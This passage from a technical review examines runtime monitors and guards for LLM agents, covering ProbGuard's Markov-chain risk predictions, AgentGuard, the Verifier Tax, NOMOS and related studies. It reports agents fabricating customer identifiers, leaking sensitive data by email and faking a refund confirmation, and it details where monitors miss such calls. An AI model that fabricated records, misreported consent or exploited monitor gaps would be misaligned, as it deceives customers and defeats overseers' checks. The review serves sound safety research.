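where "=?" asks for the probability itself instead of comparing it with a bound. A fresh query takes about 430 milliseconds. Because the chain doesn't change during operation, ProbGuard stores the answers in advance, which cuts the delay to 28 milliseconds for a model with 16 states and to under 50 for one with 32.

The system can intervene by halting the agent, alerting a person, or re-prompting the model. Re-prompting adds text identifying the rule, the current symbolic state, and the risky transition with its probability. The model then decides what to do, so re-prompting can't guarantee that it avoids a violation.

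A probabilistic shield rates each available action separately, whereas ProbGuard's chain gives one probability per state, averaged over everything the agent did from that state in the recorded runs. The monitor therefore uses the same probability whether the robot in the kitchen proposes to leave or to keep stirring.

### A stove example

Take a chain with two ordinary states. In the kitchen, the agent finishes cooking safely with probability 0.7 and leaves with the stove on with probability 0.3. Once outside, it returns with probability 0.6, and a fire follows with probability 0.4. Let $x$ be the probability of staying safe from the kitchen and $y$ the probability from outside. Then

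$$x = 0.7 + 0.3\,y, \qquad y = 0.6\,x$$

Substituting gives $x = 0.7 + 0.18x$, so $x = 0.7/0.82 \approx 0.85$ and $y \approx 0.51$. If the monitor halts the agent whenever the probability is below the threshold, the results are:

| Threshold | In the kitchen (0.85) | Outside (0.51) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | halt | halt | every run stops at once, and nobody gets dinner |
| 0.7 | continue | halt | 30% of runs stop, and no fires start |
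| 0.5 | continue | continue | the monitor never acts, and 15% of runs end in a fire |

With a threshold of 0.7, about half of the runs the monitor stops would have ended safely. More data wouldn't change this, because the state "outside" doesn't distinguish a robot that will return from one that won't. The number of states also limits the choice of threshold, so every value between 0.52 and 0.85 gives the same monitor.

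### Deadlines as countdowns

Many rules have the form "whenever $p$ happens, $q$ must follow within $K$ steps". A symbolic state doesn't record how many steps have passed since $p$, so ProbGuard pairs the Markov chain with a small automaton that counts down. The automaton starts in "idle". When $p$ happens without $q$, it moves to "wait($K$)", and each further step without $q$ lowers the number by one. If $q$ happens in time, the automaton returns to "idle". Otherwise, it moves to "violated" and stays there. PRISM can then check the deadline rule in the usual way, by checking that the pair never reaches "violated".

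The shop's rule requires an email within three steps after a refund. Suppose the agent sends the email with probability 0.5 at each step and makes no further refunds.

| Event | Automaton | Probability of meeting the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| refund | wait(2) | 0.875 |
| no email | wait(1) | 0.75 |
| no email | wait(0) | 0.5 |
| no email | violated | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the monitor intervenes two steps after the refund, when the agent still has one chance to send the email.

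The table starts at wait(2) for a three-step deadline because the published automaton allows one step more than its formula. The automaton's countdown reaches zero after $K$ steps without a response, but it reports a violation only at the next step. The extra step hardly matters for a limit of 100 steps, but one of the driving rules gives a car only two steps, or 0.2 seconds, to stop for a red light, and the automaton allows 0.3 seconds. A single response also clears every open countdown, so if the agent makes two refunds, one email satisfies the rule for both.

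The countdown makes the model larger. The longest deadline in the driving tests is $K = 200$, so the automaton has 203 states, each of which can combine with every symbolic state.

### How many traces the model needs

A chain learned from a few runs may be wrong. Wang and Wei state a guarantee of the kind known as "probably approximately correct". If $p$ is the true probability of staying safe and $\hat p$ the one computed from the learned chain, then

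$$\Pr\big(\,|\hat p - p| \le \varepsilon\,\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

The outer probability is taken over random samples of runs. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the computed value is within 10 percentage points of the true one in at least 95% of such samples.

The number of traces this requires depends on the scope of the guarantee. If it only has to cover the probability that the monitor uses at runtime, calculations for the driving models show that 185 to 1,016 traces are enough. This version uses unsmoothed frequencies, so it assumes that transitions missing from the data don't occur. A stronger guarantee, which covers a whole class of properties, takes 530 to 100,000 traces for the household models. The required number grows with the square of a factor that measures how much small errors in the transition probabilities can distort the result. In driving, this factor is between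 10 million and 100 million, because a car stays in the same symbolic state for more than 99.9% of steps. This makes the stronger guarantee infeasible for the driving models.

The experiments used 30 traces per task or scenario, so neither guarantee applies to them. Wang and Wei acknowledge this and present the results as evidence that the monitor is useful in practice with little data.

In the stove example, estimates from 30 runs can vary widely by chance. The robot would go outside about 11 times, and 4 or 5 of these trips would lead to a fire, but 3 or 6 fires would not be unusual. With the kitchen probabilities unchanged, the estimated probability of staying safe from outside would be 0.65 with 3 fires and 0.37 with 6. At a threshold of 0.5, only the monitor built from the 6-fire sample would halt a robot that has left the stove on.

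### The Markov assumption

The guarantee also assumes that the agent behaves like a Markov chain over the chosen states, meaning that the probabilities of its next state depend only on the current symbolic state. Wang and Wei call this assumption the main threat to their results and note that the sample bounds don't cover a badly chosen set of predicates.

Their stove predicates illustrate the problem. A robot that has been outside for one minute and one that has been outside for nine are both in the state "stove on, not in the kitchen, limit not reached". The chain gives them the same probability of staying safe, although the second has only a minute left. The countdown automaton would fix this, but it needs more states. Other relevant facts are harder to add. A robot that has gone to answer a long phone call is less likely to return soon than one fetching salt, but a predicate for this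 would need information about the robot's purpose.

In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) tested the assumption on an LLM agent with tools such as file access and email. They recorded 357 runs of Claude Sonnet on 40 office and programming tasks in a simulated environment. Each state combines the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Fixed rules sort the 60 combinations into five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". For example, reading customer records is a mild risk, and sending an email afterwards is a violation.

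A statistical test clearly rejected the Markov assumption. A model that used only the current state predicted the next one correctly in 75.3% of cases, compared with 81.6% for a model that used the last two states and 83.6% for one that used the last three. But using two states did not change the final warnings, so the researchers kept the simpler model.

Leaving out the kind of task had more serious effects. When Dhodapkar and Pishori fitted one chain to all tasks, the "mild" risk level came out as more dangerous than "critical", with a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps compared with 29.5%. This happened because agents that wrote to clients often went straight from mild risk to a violation, while agents that repaired servers could stay at a critical level without sending anything out. Fitting a separate chain for each of four task categories removed the reversal.

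A developer can test for such problems before relying on a chain. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents a tool, TraceToChain, that fits a chain to recorded runs and accepts it only if it passes two checks. The first compares the predicted number of steps until success with the observed number. The second tests whether a model with a two-step memory explains the data better. On 15 synthetic data sets that had a two-step memory, the first check found nothing wrong, but the second rejected the chain every time. All the tests used synthetic traces, so they show that the checks work, but not that chains fitted to real agents' runs would pass them.

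### Results in simulated households

The household experiments used SafeAgentBench, the same benchmark as the AgentSpec tests. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so its 40.63% rate of unsafe runs is weak evidence about current agents. The last two columns below, calculated from the published rates, compare each setting with the unmonitored agent.

| Response and threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed runs | Unsafe runs avoided | Completed runs lost |
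|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% | – | – |
| Halt, 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 94% | 82% |
| Halt, 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 87% | 66% |
| Halt, 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 47% | 31% |
| Halt, 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 28% | 18% |
| Re-prompt, 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 65% | 20% |

The strictest setting nearly eliminated unsafe runs, but mostly by stopping the agent from doing anything. A monitor that halted runs at random would reduce unsafe and completed runs by the same proportion. ProbGuard reduced unsafe runs by a larger proportion than completed ones at every threshold, but the difference never exceeded about 21 percentage points. The chain therefore helps predict which runs will go wrong, but only modestly, which is roughly what one would expect from 30 traces per task.

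Re-prompting gave a much better trade-off at the same threshold of 0.9. A false alarm ends the whole task when the monitor halts the agent, but only adds some reading when the monitor sends a warning. Dantas and colleagues cite the 65% reduction to support their view that runtime monitoring is the most mature way to enforce rules on agents. About one run in seven was still unsafe, and the tests don't show whether the agent responded to the warning's content or would have become more careful after any warning.

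The comparison with AgentSpec is limited, because Wang and Wei give no unsafe or completion rates for AgentSpec on these tasks. ProbGuard used 12.05% fewer tokens on average because it stopped or redirected doomed runs earlier. Wang and Wei also see an advantage in not having to write separate rules for each situation, but an expert still has to choose the predicates, define the unsafe states and list the impossible transitions.

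### Warning time and false alarms

The driving tests measured how long before a violation the monitor gave its first warning. The car ran on Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written control logic and has no LLM, so the results show that the method works on another kind of system but aren't evidence about LLM agents. The table gives average warning times in seconds for seven scenarios, each of which ended in a violation.

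| Scenario | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: stop at a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| 2: stop at a red light | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
| 3: no collision | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| 4: stop at a red light | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| 5: stop at a red light | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| 6: no collision | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| 7: stop in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
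| False alarms on safe drives | 0% | 75% | 100% |

The paper's longest warning, 38.66 seconds, comes from the threshold that also raised an alarm on every safe drive. A monitor that always sounds the alarm gives the longest possible warning, so a warning time means little without the false-alarm rate beside it. (The safe drives covered six scenarios, such as lane changes and pedestrian crossings. Since 75% of six isn't a whole number, the rate probably counts something else, such as individual drives or rules.)

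At a threshold of 0.3, which raised no false alarms, the monitor gave 6 to 16 seconds of warning in four scenarios and less than a second in the other three. Each check takes about 0.1 seconds, and Wang and Wei suggest running the monitor only once or twice per second, so a warning of 0.01 seconds would come too late to be useful.

They also compared ProbGuard with REDriver, an earlier monitor that measures how close quantities such as speed and distance are to breaking a rule. ProbGuard at 0.3 warned earlier than REDriver's strictest setting in two scenarios, later in three and at the same time in two. The paper doesn't report REDriver's false alarms, so it is hard to say which monitor is better.

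Dhodapkar and Pishori tested their monitor on 72 runs of their office agent. It detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and flagged 11.8% of the safe runs. Claude Haiku, judging each step in isolation, detected 52.6% of violations and flagged 38.2% of the safe runs. Showing it the three most recent actions raised its detection rate to 57.9% and its false-alarm rate to 47.1%.

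The category of the task may explain nearly all of these results. Across the full set of 357 runs, the agent committed a violation in all 100 communication tasks and in 80 of the 100 data-handling tasks, but in only 6 of the other 157. A monitor that flagged every communication and data-handling task before the agent had done anything would detect 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) and wrongly flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%), which is as good as the Markov chain. The chain could still be useful within one category, for instance by separating the 20 safe data-handling runs from the 80 unsafe ones, but the published results don't show that it can.

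The labels contribute to this pattern. The program that assigned them checked whether the agent had read sensitive data and then sent an email, but not what the email contained. It would have labelled the run a violation even if the agent had removed all customer details. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may have inflated the violation rate for communication tasks.

They also found that every agent eventually commits a violation if it runs for long enough without supervision. This follows from the design of the chain, in which "violated" is the only state an agent can't leave and there is no state for having finished the task. In the recorded runs, agents did finish, and 48% of them had committed no violation. Removing safe completion from the stove example would likewise raise the probability of an eventual fire from 15% to 100%. This is why they use the probability of a violation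 within the next few steps instead.

### AgentGuard: learning during operation

ProbGuard learns its chain in advance and does not update it, which is a weakness if conditions change after deployment. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes to keep learning while the agent runs. A logger turns each tool call into a transition between states the developer has defined. A background program updates the model from these transitions and regularly passes it to Storm, another probabilistic model checker. If a result crosses a threshold, AgentGuard can alert a person or trigger an automatic response.

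AgentGuard's example is RepairAgent, an LLM agent that fixes software bugs with 14 tools. Its states include "understand the bug", "collect information" and "try to fix the bug", and each run ends in success or failure. AgentGuard queries the maximum probability of a successful fix and the minimum expected number of steps until the agent finishes. A very high number of steps suggests that the agent is stuck in a loop, so the program could stop it before it uses up its budget.

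AgentGuard's model is a Markov decision process, as in probabilistic shields, so it has no probabilities for the agent's own choices. A query therefore gives the result for the best or the worst possible sequence of choices. In the stove example, suppose the agent can choose in the kitchen whether to finish or to leave, while the outcome outside remains a matter of chance. The probability of a fire is then:

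| Model | From the kitchen | From outside |
|---|---|---|
| Markov chain, with the agent's usual habits | 15% | 49% |
| Decision process, best choices | 0% | 40% |
| Decision process, worst choices | 100% | 100% |

The agent finishes cooking if it makes the best choices, and keeps leaving until something burns if it makes the worst. Neither figure predicts what this particular agent will do. A maximum probability of success is likewise an upper limit, and a repair agent that chooses poorly may fall far short of it. A low maximum is still informative, because it means that even good choices probably won't make the run succeed.

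Koohestani presents AgentGuard as a proof of concept and reports no measurements of how well its predictions match what agents do. Developers also have to define the states by hand and revise them whenever the agent changes.

Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues (2026), in *TriCEGAR*, try to remove this manual work. Their program records variables such as the number of files written and whether the tests have passed, then builds a decision tree that sorts situations into states. The program chooses the question at each branch whose answer best predicts which tool the agent will call next. This needs no labels, since the next tool is always in the log.

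However, a fact that matters for safety may not help to predict the next tool. For example, a shop agent that never checks whether the customer owns an order makes the same calls either way. Ownership then doesn't help to predict the next tool, so the tree would put permitted and forbidden orders into the same state. The worse the agent is at following the ownership rule, the less likely the tree is to include ownership, which is needed to enforce the rule.

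The design calls for correcting such mistakes by splitting the state responsible when the model checker finds a risky path that no recorded run supports. The prototype doesn't do this yet, and splitting wouldn't necessarily help with ownership, because it also depends on predicting the next tool. Koohestani and colleagues tested the prototype on 1,000 ordinary traces of random file operations and 1,000 traces with planted anomalies. It detected unusually long or short runs and unusual proportions of reading and writing, but raised many false alarms about the proportions.

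The prototype warns when the minimum probability of failure exceeds a threshold. For the robot in the kitchen, that minimum is zero, so the prototype would not warn however often the robot wanders off.

### When the present is uncertain too

ProbGuard assumes that the current state is known and only the future is uncertain. But many facts about an agent's situation come from classifiers that make mistakes, such as a personal-data detector. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calculates how likely a proposed call is to break a rule, given such uncertain facts.

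In their example, an agent wants to send an outside service a text based on two user messages. The rule forbids this if either message concerns a certain company's confidential business. A classifier puts the probability at 0.45 for one message and 0.25 for the other. A monitor that converts each number into yes or no at 0.5 gets two noes and allows the call. But the probability that at least one message is confidential is

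$$1 - 0.55 \times 0.75 \approx 0.59$$

if the two judgments are independent. If they aren't, it can be as high as $0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70$. With a limit of 0.5 on the combined risk, a monitor that uses this upper bound blocks the call.

Assuming that errors are independent is risky for agents, because the same classifier tends to repeat its mistakes. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore compute a bound on the risk that holds however the errors are related. The exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of facts, so they use a faster one that never underestimates the worst-case risk implied by the stated probabilities. It can overestimate that risk and block more than necessary.

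The guarantee depends on those probabilities being right. An engineer can estimate a detector's error rate by running it on examples with known answers, but the guarantee then assumes that an attacker can't make the detector fail more often than it did on those examples. This is a strong assumption if the attacker writes the text that the detector reads.

### Language models as predictors

A monitor can use a language model instead of a Markov chain to predict what a proposed action will lead to. This requires no predicates or recorded runs, and the model can use the whole history. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with four recent models on office-type workflows and household tasks. In one setting, the agent could request a prediction but was free to ignore it. In a stricter setting, a guard checked actions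 in advance and blocked those predicted to have bad outcomes.

The strict setting improved safety for all four models on the workflows. GPT-5.6 Terra's safety score rose from 72.5 to 78.3 out of 100, while its task completion score fell from 89.8 to 85.2. On the household tasks, the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed as safe rose from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini 3.7 Flash but fell for the other three models. The checks also multiplied token use by about six on the workflows and three on the household tasks.

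The predictions became less reliable further ahead. Several models recognised far fewer of the risky steps beyond the current action. Their overall accuracy hardly fell, because most steps are harmless and a model that always predicts "safe" is usually right.

The most revealing experiment replaced the predictions with faulty ones. These are the scores of Qwen3.5-27B on the workflows:

| Predictions in the strict setting | Safety | Task completion |
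|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Results of a trial run in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Reversed predictions produced the highest safety score, presumably because an agent that can hardly do anything breaks few rules. Irrelevant text also scored higher on safety than the real predictions. The safety score alone therefore can't show that a guard predicts anything, and the same doubt applies to ProbGuard's strictest halting results. In the sandbox row, the guard saw what the action did in a copy of the environment, yet violations still occurred later in the run.

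When agents could choose whether to consult the predictor, they consulted it in 25% to 47% of the workflow runs. They changed their planned action in about nine out of ten cases, but safety improved in at most a fifth. ProbGuard's re-prompting also relies on the agent to make good use of a warning. Giving the same agent warnings that contain random probabilities would show how much of the 65% reduction came from the Markov chain.

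## What happens to the task when actions are blocked

After a guard blocks a forbidden call, the customer still wants the refund or the exchange. The agent may find a permitted way to provide it, give up, or keep proposing forbidden calls. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, sort finished episodes by what became of the task:

- **Safe success:** the agent completed the task and broke no rule.
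- **Unsafe success:** the agent completed the task but broke at least one rule.
- **Failure:** the agent did not complete the task, whether or not it broke a rule.

The safe success rate measures the same thing as the utility Kamath and colleagues report for Agent-C. A benchmark's ordinary success rate counts both safe and unsafe successes.

### Ten invented episodes

Suppose the shop's agent serves ten customers without a guard. It handles three correctly and fails three. For the other four, it completes the task but reads the order before authenticating the customer.

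An accurate guard blocks the premature lookup in those four episodes. The agent then authenticates the customer and finishes the job in one of them, and gives up in the other three. A less accurate guard also blocks these four lookups, but it blocks a permitted call in two of the three safe episodes too, and the agent gives up in both.

| | No guard | Accurate guard | Less accurate guard |
|---|---|---|---|
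| Safe success | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Unsafe success | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Failure | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| All successes | 7 | 4 | 2 |

The accurate guard lowers ordinary success from 70% to 40% and raises safe success from 30% to 40%. It can't ruin an episode that would have been safe without it, because it blocks nothing in such an episode. If adding a guard lowers safe success, the guard blocked permitted calls, the checks used up the agent's time or turns, or the difference is due to chance.

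### The Verifier Tax experiment

Sah and colleagues ran two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on all of τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. They used three architectures:

- **Tool-Calling:** the model proposes calls, which run immediately.
- **Triad:** the same model plans, proposes a call, and then acts as a verifier that approves or rejects it. The verifier's instructions don't include the domain's policy.
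- **Triad-Safety:** the same, with policy rules added to the verifier's instructions.

After a rejection, the agent reads the reason and tries again, up to three times per turn. With three runs per task, there were 2,970 episodes. A script searched the records for changes made before an identity check, irreversible changes made without the customer's explicit agreement, and made-up identifiers. Each cell gives the safe success rate and then the unsafe success rate, in percent.

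| Model and domain | Tool-Calling | Triad | Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0 / 22.7 | 0.7 / 24.7 | 0.0 / 23.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0 / 21.2 | 0.0 / 20.0 | 0.6 / 20.9 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7 / 28.0 | 5.3 / 20.7 | 4.7 / 20.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6 / 2.3 | 4.4 / 1.2 | 2.9 / 2.6 |

Safe success was never lower with a verifier than without one, so the table gives no evidence that blocking reduced it. Safe success was below 5% in 11 of the 12 combinations, but it was already that low without a verifier.

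The paper contrasts these low rates with a verifier that intercepted up to 94% of violations. Its abstract gives this figure as a share of non-compliant actions, but its introduction and conclusion give it as a share of episodes. The results section calculates it per proposed call, at 94.1% for GPT-OSS-20B in retail. A per-call rate can be much higher than the per-episode rate. For example, if an agent proposes five forbidden calls in an episode and the verifier independently catches each with probability 0.94, it catches all five in only $0.94^5 \approx 73\%$ of such episodes.

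Even the per-call figure is hard to reconcile with the table. A verifier that blocked 94% of forbidden calls should have sharply reduced the rate of unsafe success, yet the rate for GPT-OSS-20B in retail stayed at about 21%.

The two architectures with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as Tool-Calling, which is the "tax" in the paper's title. Much of this overhead remains even when the verifier approves everything, because planning and checking require language model calls at every turn. An SMT solver or a monitor doesn't add such calls.

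### John Doe, postcode 12345

Most of GPT-OSS-20B's retail violations were invented identifiers. In one Tool-Calling episode, a customer wanted to change a delivery address but was reluctant to give personal details. The agent searched for a customer called John Doe with the postcode 12345. Sah and colleagues report that the tool accepted the search and the episode counted as a success.

In the paper's breakdown of violations, 93.7% of this model's retail episodes contain invented identifiers, though elsewhere the paper gives the same figure as a share of unsafe successes. For GLM-4-9B, invented identifiers appear in 45.9% of retail episodes and 68.9% of airline episodes.

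The verifier could hardly stop these calls, because its instructions were to approve every tool that searches for a customer. The exemption had a good reason, since an agent has to search for a customer to authenticate them. But it covers exactly the calls that contain invented names, which probably explains how a high interception rate and a high rate of unsafe success could occur together. Sah and colleagues propose a provenance check, a program that rejects any identifier that doesn't appear earlier in the session.

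The script may also have flagged too much. Its definition covers identifiers "not grounded in retrieved environment state", which, read literally, includes an order number the customer typed into the chat. The researchers cross-checked the script's labels with GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two models under test, and do not report any human review.

### Limits of the evidence

The verifier was a small language model with a prompt. The experiment involved no formal rules, so it doesn't show that formal enforcement fails.

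It also let the last proposal through by default after three rejections in one turn. This happened in only 28 episodes. When Sah and colleagues recalculated the results counting those episodes as failures, one success rate changed, by a single episode.

Allowing more turns would not have helped much. In a separate series of retail runs, raising GPT-OSS-20B's limit from 15 to 30 turns increased its success rate from 3.2% to 5.2%, and limits of up to 80 turns brought no further improvement. However, the same model succeeded in about 21% of the main retail runs. The researchers attribute the difference to randomness in the simulated customer, which seems a weak explanation for a gap this large.

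### Recovery after a block

According to the paper's abstract, GPT-OSS-20B recovered from blocks in 21% of cases on simpler tasks and in almost none in retail. These figures seem to come from separate "policy recovery" and "safety recovery" columns in the results. Policy recovery under Triad-Safety was similar in the two domains, at 20.9% in airline and 17.4% in retail. The near-zero figure is for safety recovery in retail and is based on three cases. "Recovery" means only that the agent completed the task after an intervention, so it can include unsafe successes.

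Another breakdown covers all 1,980 episodes that had a verifier:

| What went wrong in the episode | Task success |
|---|---|
| nothing | 21.3% |
| verifier rejection only | 18.7% |
| tool error only | 13.1% |
| both | 7.7% |

Episodes in which a rejected action was the only problem succeeded nearly as often as episodes with no problems. The two groups may differ in difficulty, but there is no sign in these figures that a rejection alone usually ends the task.

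An agent can also recover by refusing the request. In one airline episode, a customer claimed to have booked ten hours earlier and demanded a full refund. The agent began to process the refund, but the verifier rejected it because the booking was more than 24 hours old. The agent then explained the rule and transferred the customer to a human, which was the correct outcome.

Dantas and colleagues suggest that recovery might be hard because models may have seen few conversations with blocked calls in training. A block would then put the agent in an unfamiliar situation, where it makes more mistakes, which lead to more unfamiliar situations. For an agent that learned by imitation and has an error rate of $\varepsilon$ per step, mistakes over $T$ steps can then grow like $T^2\varepsilon$ instead of $T\varepsilon$. They present this as a hypothesis that nobody has tested on blocked agents.

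A block also calls for a different response from most errors, because an agent can't fix it by repeating the call, as it can with a timeout. In *ToolMisuseBench* (2026), simple repair loops recovered from about half of the timeouts but completed none of the tasks with authorization faults.

### Why Agent-C's results look so different

Safe success on the ordinary tasks rose for every model under Agent-C. Several factors could explain why this contrasts with the Verifier Tax results.

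Stronger models can't be the main explanation. Qwen3-8B is smaller than both models in the Verifier Tax study, yet its safe success in retail rose from 11.3% to 42.1% with Agent-C. However, the Agent-C study used a stronger model to simulate the customer (Claude Sonnet 4.5) than the Verifier Tax study did (Qwen2.5-7B). A confused simulated customer can make a task fail, but neither study measured how often this happened.

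Dantas and colleagues attribute Agent-C's gain to its ability to generate a compliant alternative instead of only blocking. Backtracking explains little of the gain, since most of it remained when Agent-C resent the prompt instead. But both versions let the agent try again, so comparing them can't show how much a second attempt helps. The results for VeriGuard and ProbGuard suggest that it helps a lot, because agents completed many more tasks when the guard prompted a new attempt than when it only blocked or halted them.

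The treatment of identifiers is probably more important. Under Agent-C's authentication rule, a search for John Doe would normally find nobody, so the agent would not gain access to any order. If the agent then asked for the customer's real details and finished the task, Kamath and colleagues would count a safe success, but Sah and colleagues would count an unsafe one because of the earlier guess. Part of the conflict therefore likely comes from different definitions. No experiment has run Agent-C without its database lookups to measure their effect.

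### Deterministic gates on airline and retail tasks

None of the 2026 studies discussed here repeats the Verifier Tax experiment with a formal checker. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) come closest with *NOMOS*, which compiles a written policy into rules that an ordinary program checks before each tool call. They tested two open-weight agents on τ²-bench and used a separate, hand-written set of rules to count violations among the calls that change data. Arrows run from the result without this check to the result with it.

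| Agent and domain | All successes | Safe successes | Changes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B, airline | 39.2% → 47.6% | 32.4% → 47.6% | 1.41 → 0.46 |
| Gemma 4 26B, retail | 52.4% → 50.2% | 41.0% → 47.8% | 1.34 → 1.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, airline | 22.8% → 46.8% | 18.4% → 46.8% | 1.65 → 0.11 |

The retail row resembles the accurate guard in the invented example, with more safe successes and slightly fewer successes overall, although the overall drop is within the margin of error. The gain in safe successes depends on how one reads the confirmation rule. If a single "yes" may cover several announced changes, safe success without the gate is 47.1%, and the gain shrinks to 0.7 points.

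In the airline domain, even ordinary success rose. A forbidden cancellation leaves the wrong data in the database, so the benchmark scores the run as a failure, and blocking the cancellation gives the agent another chance. Many airline tasks also require no change to the database. The guarded Llama agent succeeded in 117 of 250 runs but made only 28 changes, so it changed nothing in at least 89 of its successes. An agent that does almost nothing can score well on tasks where it should refuse, but it would be little use to customers with permitted requests.

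Yu and colleagues also built a language-model verifier that reads the whole conversation. Its task success didn't differ significantly from that of the fixed-rule gate, but runs took 74% longer. When the verifier used a local model, the share of tasks solved in all five runs fell to 16%, compared with 32% for the gate.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, wrote four checks by hand for the airline tasks of τ²-bench that read the database before a change runs. The checks raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repetition with new random seeds gave nearly the same gain. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers didn't repeat this test and call the result suggestive. These rates measure ordinary success, and the study doesn't report safe success.

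Nearly all of GPT-4o mini's gain came from the check on cancellations, which made 161 blocks, all correct. The baggage check was right in only 2 of its 42 blocks, and success went up when Reddy and colleagues removed it. In one task the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five runs. The rejection messages may also have helped, but the researchers didn't test blocks without an explanation. The checks brought no gain on eight retail tasks, because the retail tools already reject many forbidden calls.

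### When the task needs the blocked action

Some rules block actions that the task requires. In the Slack tasks of AgentDojo, Yu and colleagues allowed the agent to write only to people, channels and addresses that the user had named. This cut the attack success rate from 70.5% to zero, but it also cut the agent's success rate on tasks without an attack from 90.5% to 14.3%. Many legitimate Slack tasks require the agent to find a name by reading and then write to that person, and the rule blocks this just as it blocks a message sent on an attacker's instruction. On the travel tasks, the agent's success rate without an attack fell by only 5 points.

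A faulty rule can even stop the agent at the first step of every conversation. One rule that a language model extracted from the retail policy would have blocked every tool until the agent had authenticated the customer, including the two tools that perform authentication. A check of the rules against the tool descriptions caught the mistake.

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar et al., 2026) measured how restrictions affect coding agents based on newer models. The restrictions were operating-system permissions rather than temporal rules: limited internet access, a mostly read-only file system and no administrator rights. Nobody told the agents about them, and a blocked action produced only an ordinary error message. All twelve agents, including ones based on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed fewer of the 89 tasks when restricted. The losses ranged from 7.1 points for Grok 4.5 to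 18.3 for Claude Sonnet 5, and costs rose by 16% to 167%.

The restrictions made seven of the tasks impossible, which can account for at most 8 points of any agent's loss. Davidovich and colleagues confirmed that the other 82 still had a permitted solution, so most of Claude Sonnet 5's loss came from tasks it could still have solved. The additional failures were mostly runs that ran out of time or ended with a wrong solution, and few agents stopped early. Strong models can also fail to find a permitted solution, at least when they aren't told which rule blocked them.

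### How certain the finding is

Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the field's main claims with GRADE, a four-level scheme from medicine. They give the verifier tax the lowest rating, "Very Low", meaning the true figures are likely to differ substantially from the published ones. They lower the rating one level for the study's limitations, since it reports no confidence intervals for the 94% and the 5%. They lower it another level because the tests cover only τ-bench's customer-service tasks, and a third because the claim rests on a single study.

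They found no independent replication. They cite, only as context, two other benchmarks where agents often fail to complete tasks safely. On one of these, the best agent both completed the task and followed every safety constraint in fewer than 40% of tasks. No guard was blocking its actions, so this result can't show what blocking does.

The review states the claim as "Enforcement reduces SSR" (safe success rate). That goes further than the results of Sah and colleagues, in which safe success never fell below the level without a verifier. The review also gives a "Very Low" rating, for the same three kinds of reason, to the opposing claim that runtime enforcement achieves 100% conformance in closed domains, which rests on Agent-C and AgentSpec.

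## Why conformance to a specification does not guarantee a safe outcome

The proofs behind systems such as Agent-C show that a recorded trace satisfies a set of formulas. Whether anyone is harmed also depends on the world outside the trace, so guaranteeing a safe outcome requires further assumptions, most of which a solver cannot check.

### The guarantee as a conditional

If the checker works correctly, the recorded trace satisfies the formal rules $\varphi$. For the agent's actual behaviour to satisfy them too, three more conditions must hold:

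- **Record:** the events in the trace match what happened.
- **Mediation:** every action with consequences passes the check.
- **State:** the facts that the checker looks up are true, and are still true when the call runs.

Getting from the rules to a safe outcome takes two more:

- **Translation:** a run that satisfies $\varphi$ also follows the written policy.
- **Coverage:** a run that follows the policy causes no harm.

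Together they give

$$\mathit{Record} \land \mathit{Mediation} \land \mathit{State} \land \mathit{Translation} \land \mathit{Coverage} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{safe outcome}$$

If a conforming run causes harm and the checker has no bug, at least one of the five assumptions was false in that run. If assumption $i$ fails in a share $p_i$ of runs, harm can occur in at most a share $\sum_i p_i$ of runs. For example, if each of the five assumptions fails in 1% of runs, up to 5% of runs could end in harm even though every trace passed, and a faster or more powerful solver would not lower that limit.

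Guarantees based on estimated probabilities, such as ProbGuard's, need a sixth assumption, **stability**: future conditions resemble those in which someone collected the data.

### A refund that satisfies every rule

Mia has two delivered orders from the shop, W1 and W3, and each contains a desk lamp. She uses the lamp from W1 every day. The one from W3 arrived broken, and she asks the agent for her money back. The shop's rules resemble Agent-C's. Here is the trace:

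```
1  authenticate(email = "mia@example.com")            -> customer: mia
2  read_order(order = "W1")                           -> owner: mia, delivered, paid with: card_1
3  action_confirmed(action = "refund", order = "W1")  -> recorded
4  refund(order = "W1", to = "card_1")                -> accepted
```

The agent opened the wrong order. At step 3 it recorded a confirmation without having asked Mia anything.

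| Rule for refunds | What the checker finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The order's owner has authenticated | owner mia, authenticated mia | pass |
| The order has been delivered | status "delivered" | pass |
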